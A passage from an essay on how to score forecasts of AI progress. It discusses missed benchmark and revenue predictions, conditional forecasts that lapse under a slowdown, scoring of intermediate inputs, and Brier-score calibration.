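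In another forecast, made in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI scored 94% in September 2026. He attributes such misses partly to how he handled a speedup in progress in 2024. He placed his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. This was a technical error, and he corrected it by the end of 2025.

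The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for the leading developers was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

Company leaders came out best, and his rule of thumb for them is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. But scoring forecasts before their deadline favours bold forecasters. If AI has already passed a December forecast by October, that forecast was clearly too low, while one that is too high can still be called "on track" until the year ends.

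### When a forecast lapses

All these checks concern forecasts that can be compared with a result. A full-speed forecast cannot always be compared this way, because it assumes no slowdown. If Congress passed a strict compute cap in 2027 and TED-AI did not arrive by 2028, the forecast would lapse, and nobody could tell from the outcome whether it had been right about the technology.

A vague assumption protects a forecaster most. Suppose she makes 100 forecasts that assume work continues at full speed, gives each a 70% chance, and only 50 of the events happen. She is overconfident. But if she can excuse half of the 50 misses by blaming some pause or regulation, she is left with 50 successes out of 75, or 67%, and looks well calibrated.

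Genuine lapses can also make a good forecaster look bad. In the earlier example of 100 futures, a forecaster who gave TED-AI a 50% chance at full speed was right. But once the 25 futures with an intervention are excluded, TED-AI appears in only a third of the remaining 75, so her forecast looks too high. If slowdowns are more common when the engineering is hard, her forecast will look too low instead.

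The most practical remedy is to score the inputs, because they can be checked before a slowdown is likely to begin. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a simple extrapolation of how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, expected the gain above 1 to double every five months, and thought that Automated Coder would need a factor of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. The same assumptions give a factor of 3 in January 2027, and that forecast could still be scored if a law halted research in February and made the 2028 date untestable.

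Somebody still has to measure the factor, and estimates disagree widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. The forecaster should therefore name the measurement that will count, and its starting value, when she publishes. Otherwise she may have to regrade her own forecast, as happened with *AI 2027*.

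Accurate forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms don't guarantee an accurate date. Cotra could have predicted all three perfectly and still have misjudged how much computation training would require. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark results therefore does little to help choose between forecasters who disagree about the end of the century.

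Another remedy is to publish the chance that the assumption will hold, along with an unconditional forecast. Both can be scored whatever happens, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving if development continues at full speed, puts the chance that nobody slows it down at 80%, and gives TED-AI a 40% chance overall. If a slowdown comes and TED-AI does not arrive, the full-speed forecast can't be scored, but the 80% scores 0.64 and the 40% scores 0.16. Had she been 95% sure that nobody would intervene, that forecast would have scored 0.90. One result proves little, but scores from many forecasts would show whether she keeps misjudging governments.

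Forecasters also need to specify in advance what would breach the assumption and who will decide whether it has been breached. Without this, a question can become impossible to score, as happened in the AI Digest survey. Participants gave a median probability of 40% that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025. The organisers could have named a substitute measure beforehand, or an outside panel to judge the question if the category disappeared.

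For a timeline, such a panel should rule soon after each possible breach, while nobody yet knows whether AI will arrive by the deadline. Once the outcome is known, everyone will be tempted to excuse the forecasts they liked. The panel should also record the date of the breach, because what happened before it still counts toward the score. If a forecaster gave TED-AI a 90% chance of arriving by June 2027, and it had not arrived when a treaty stopped the work in July, her forecast was still badly wrong, because the treaty came after her deadline.
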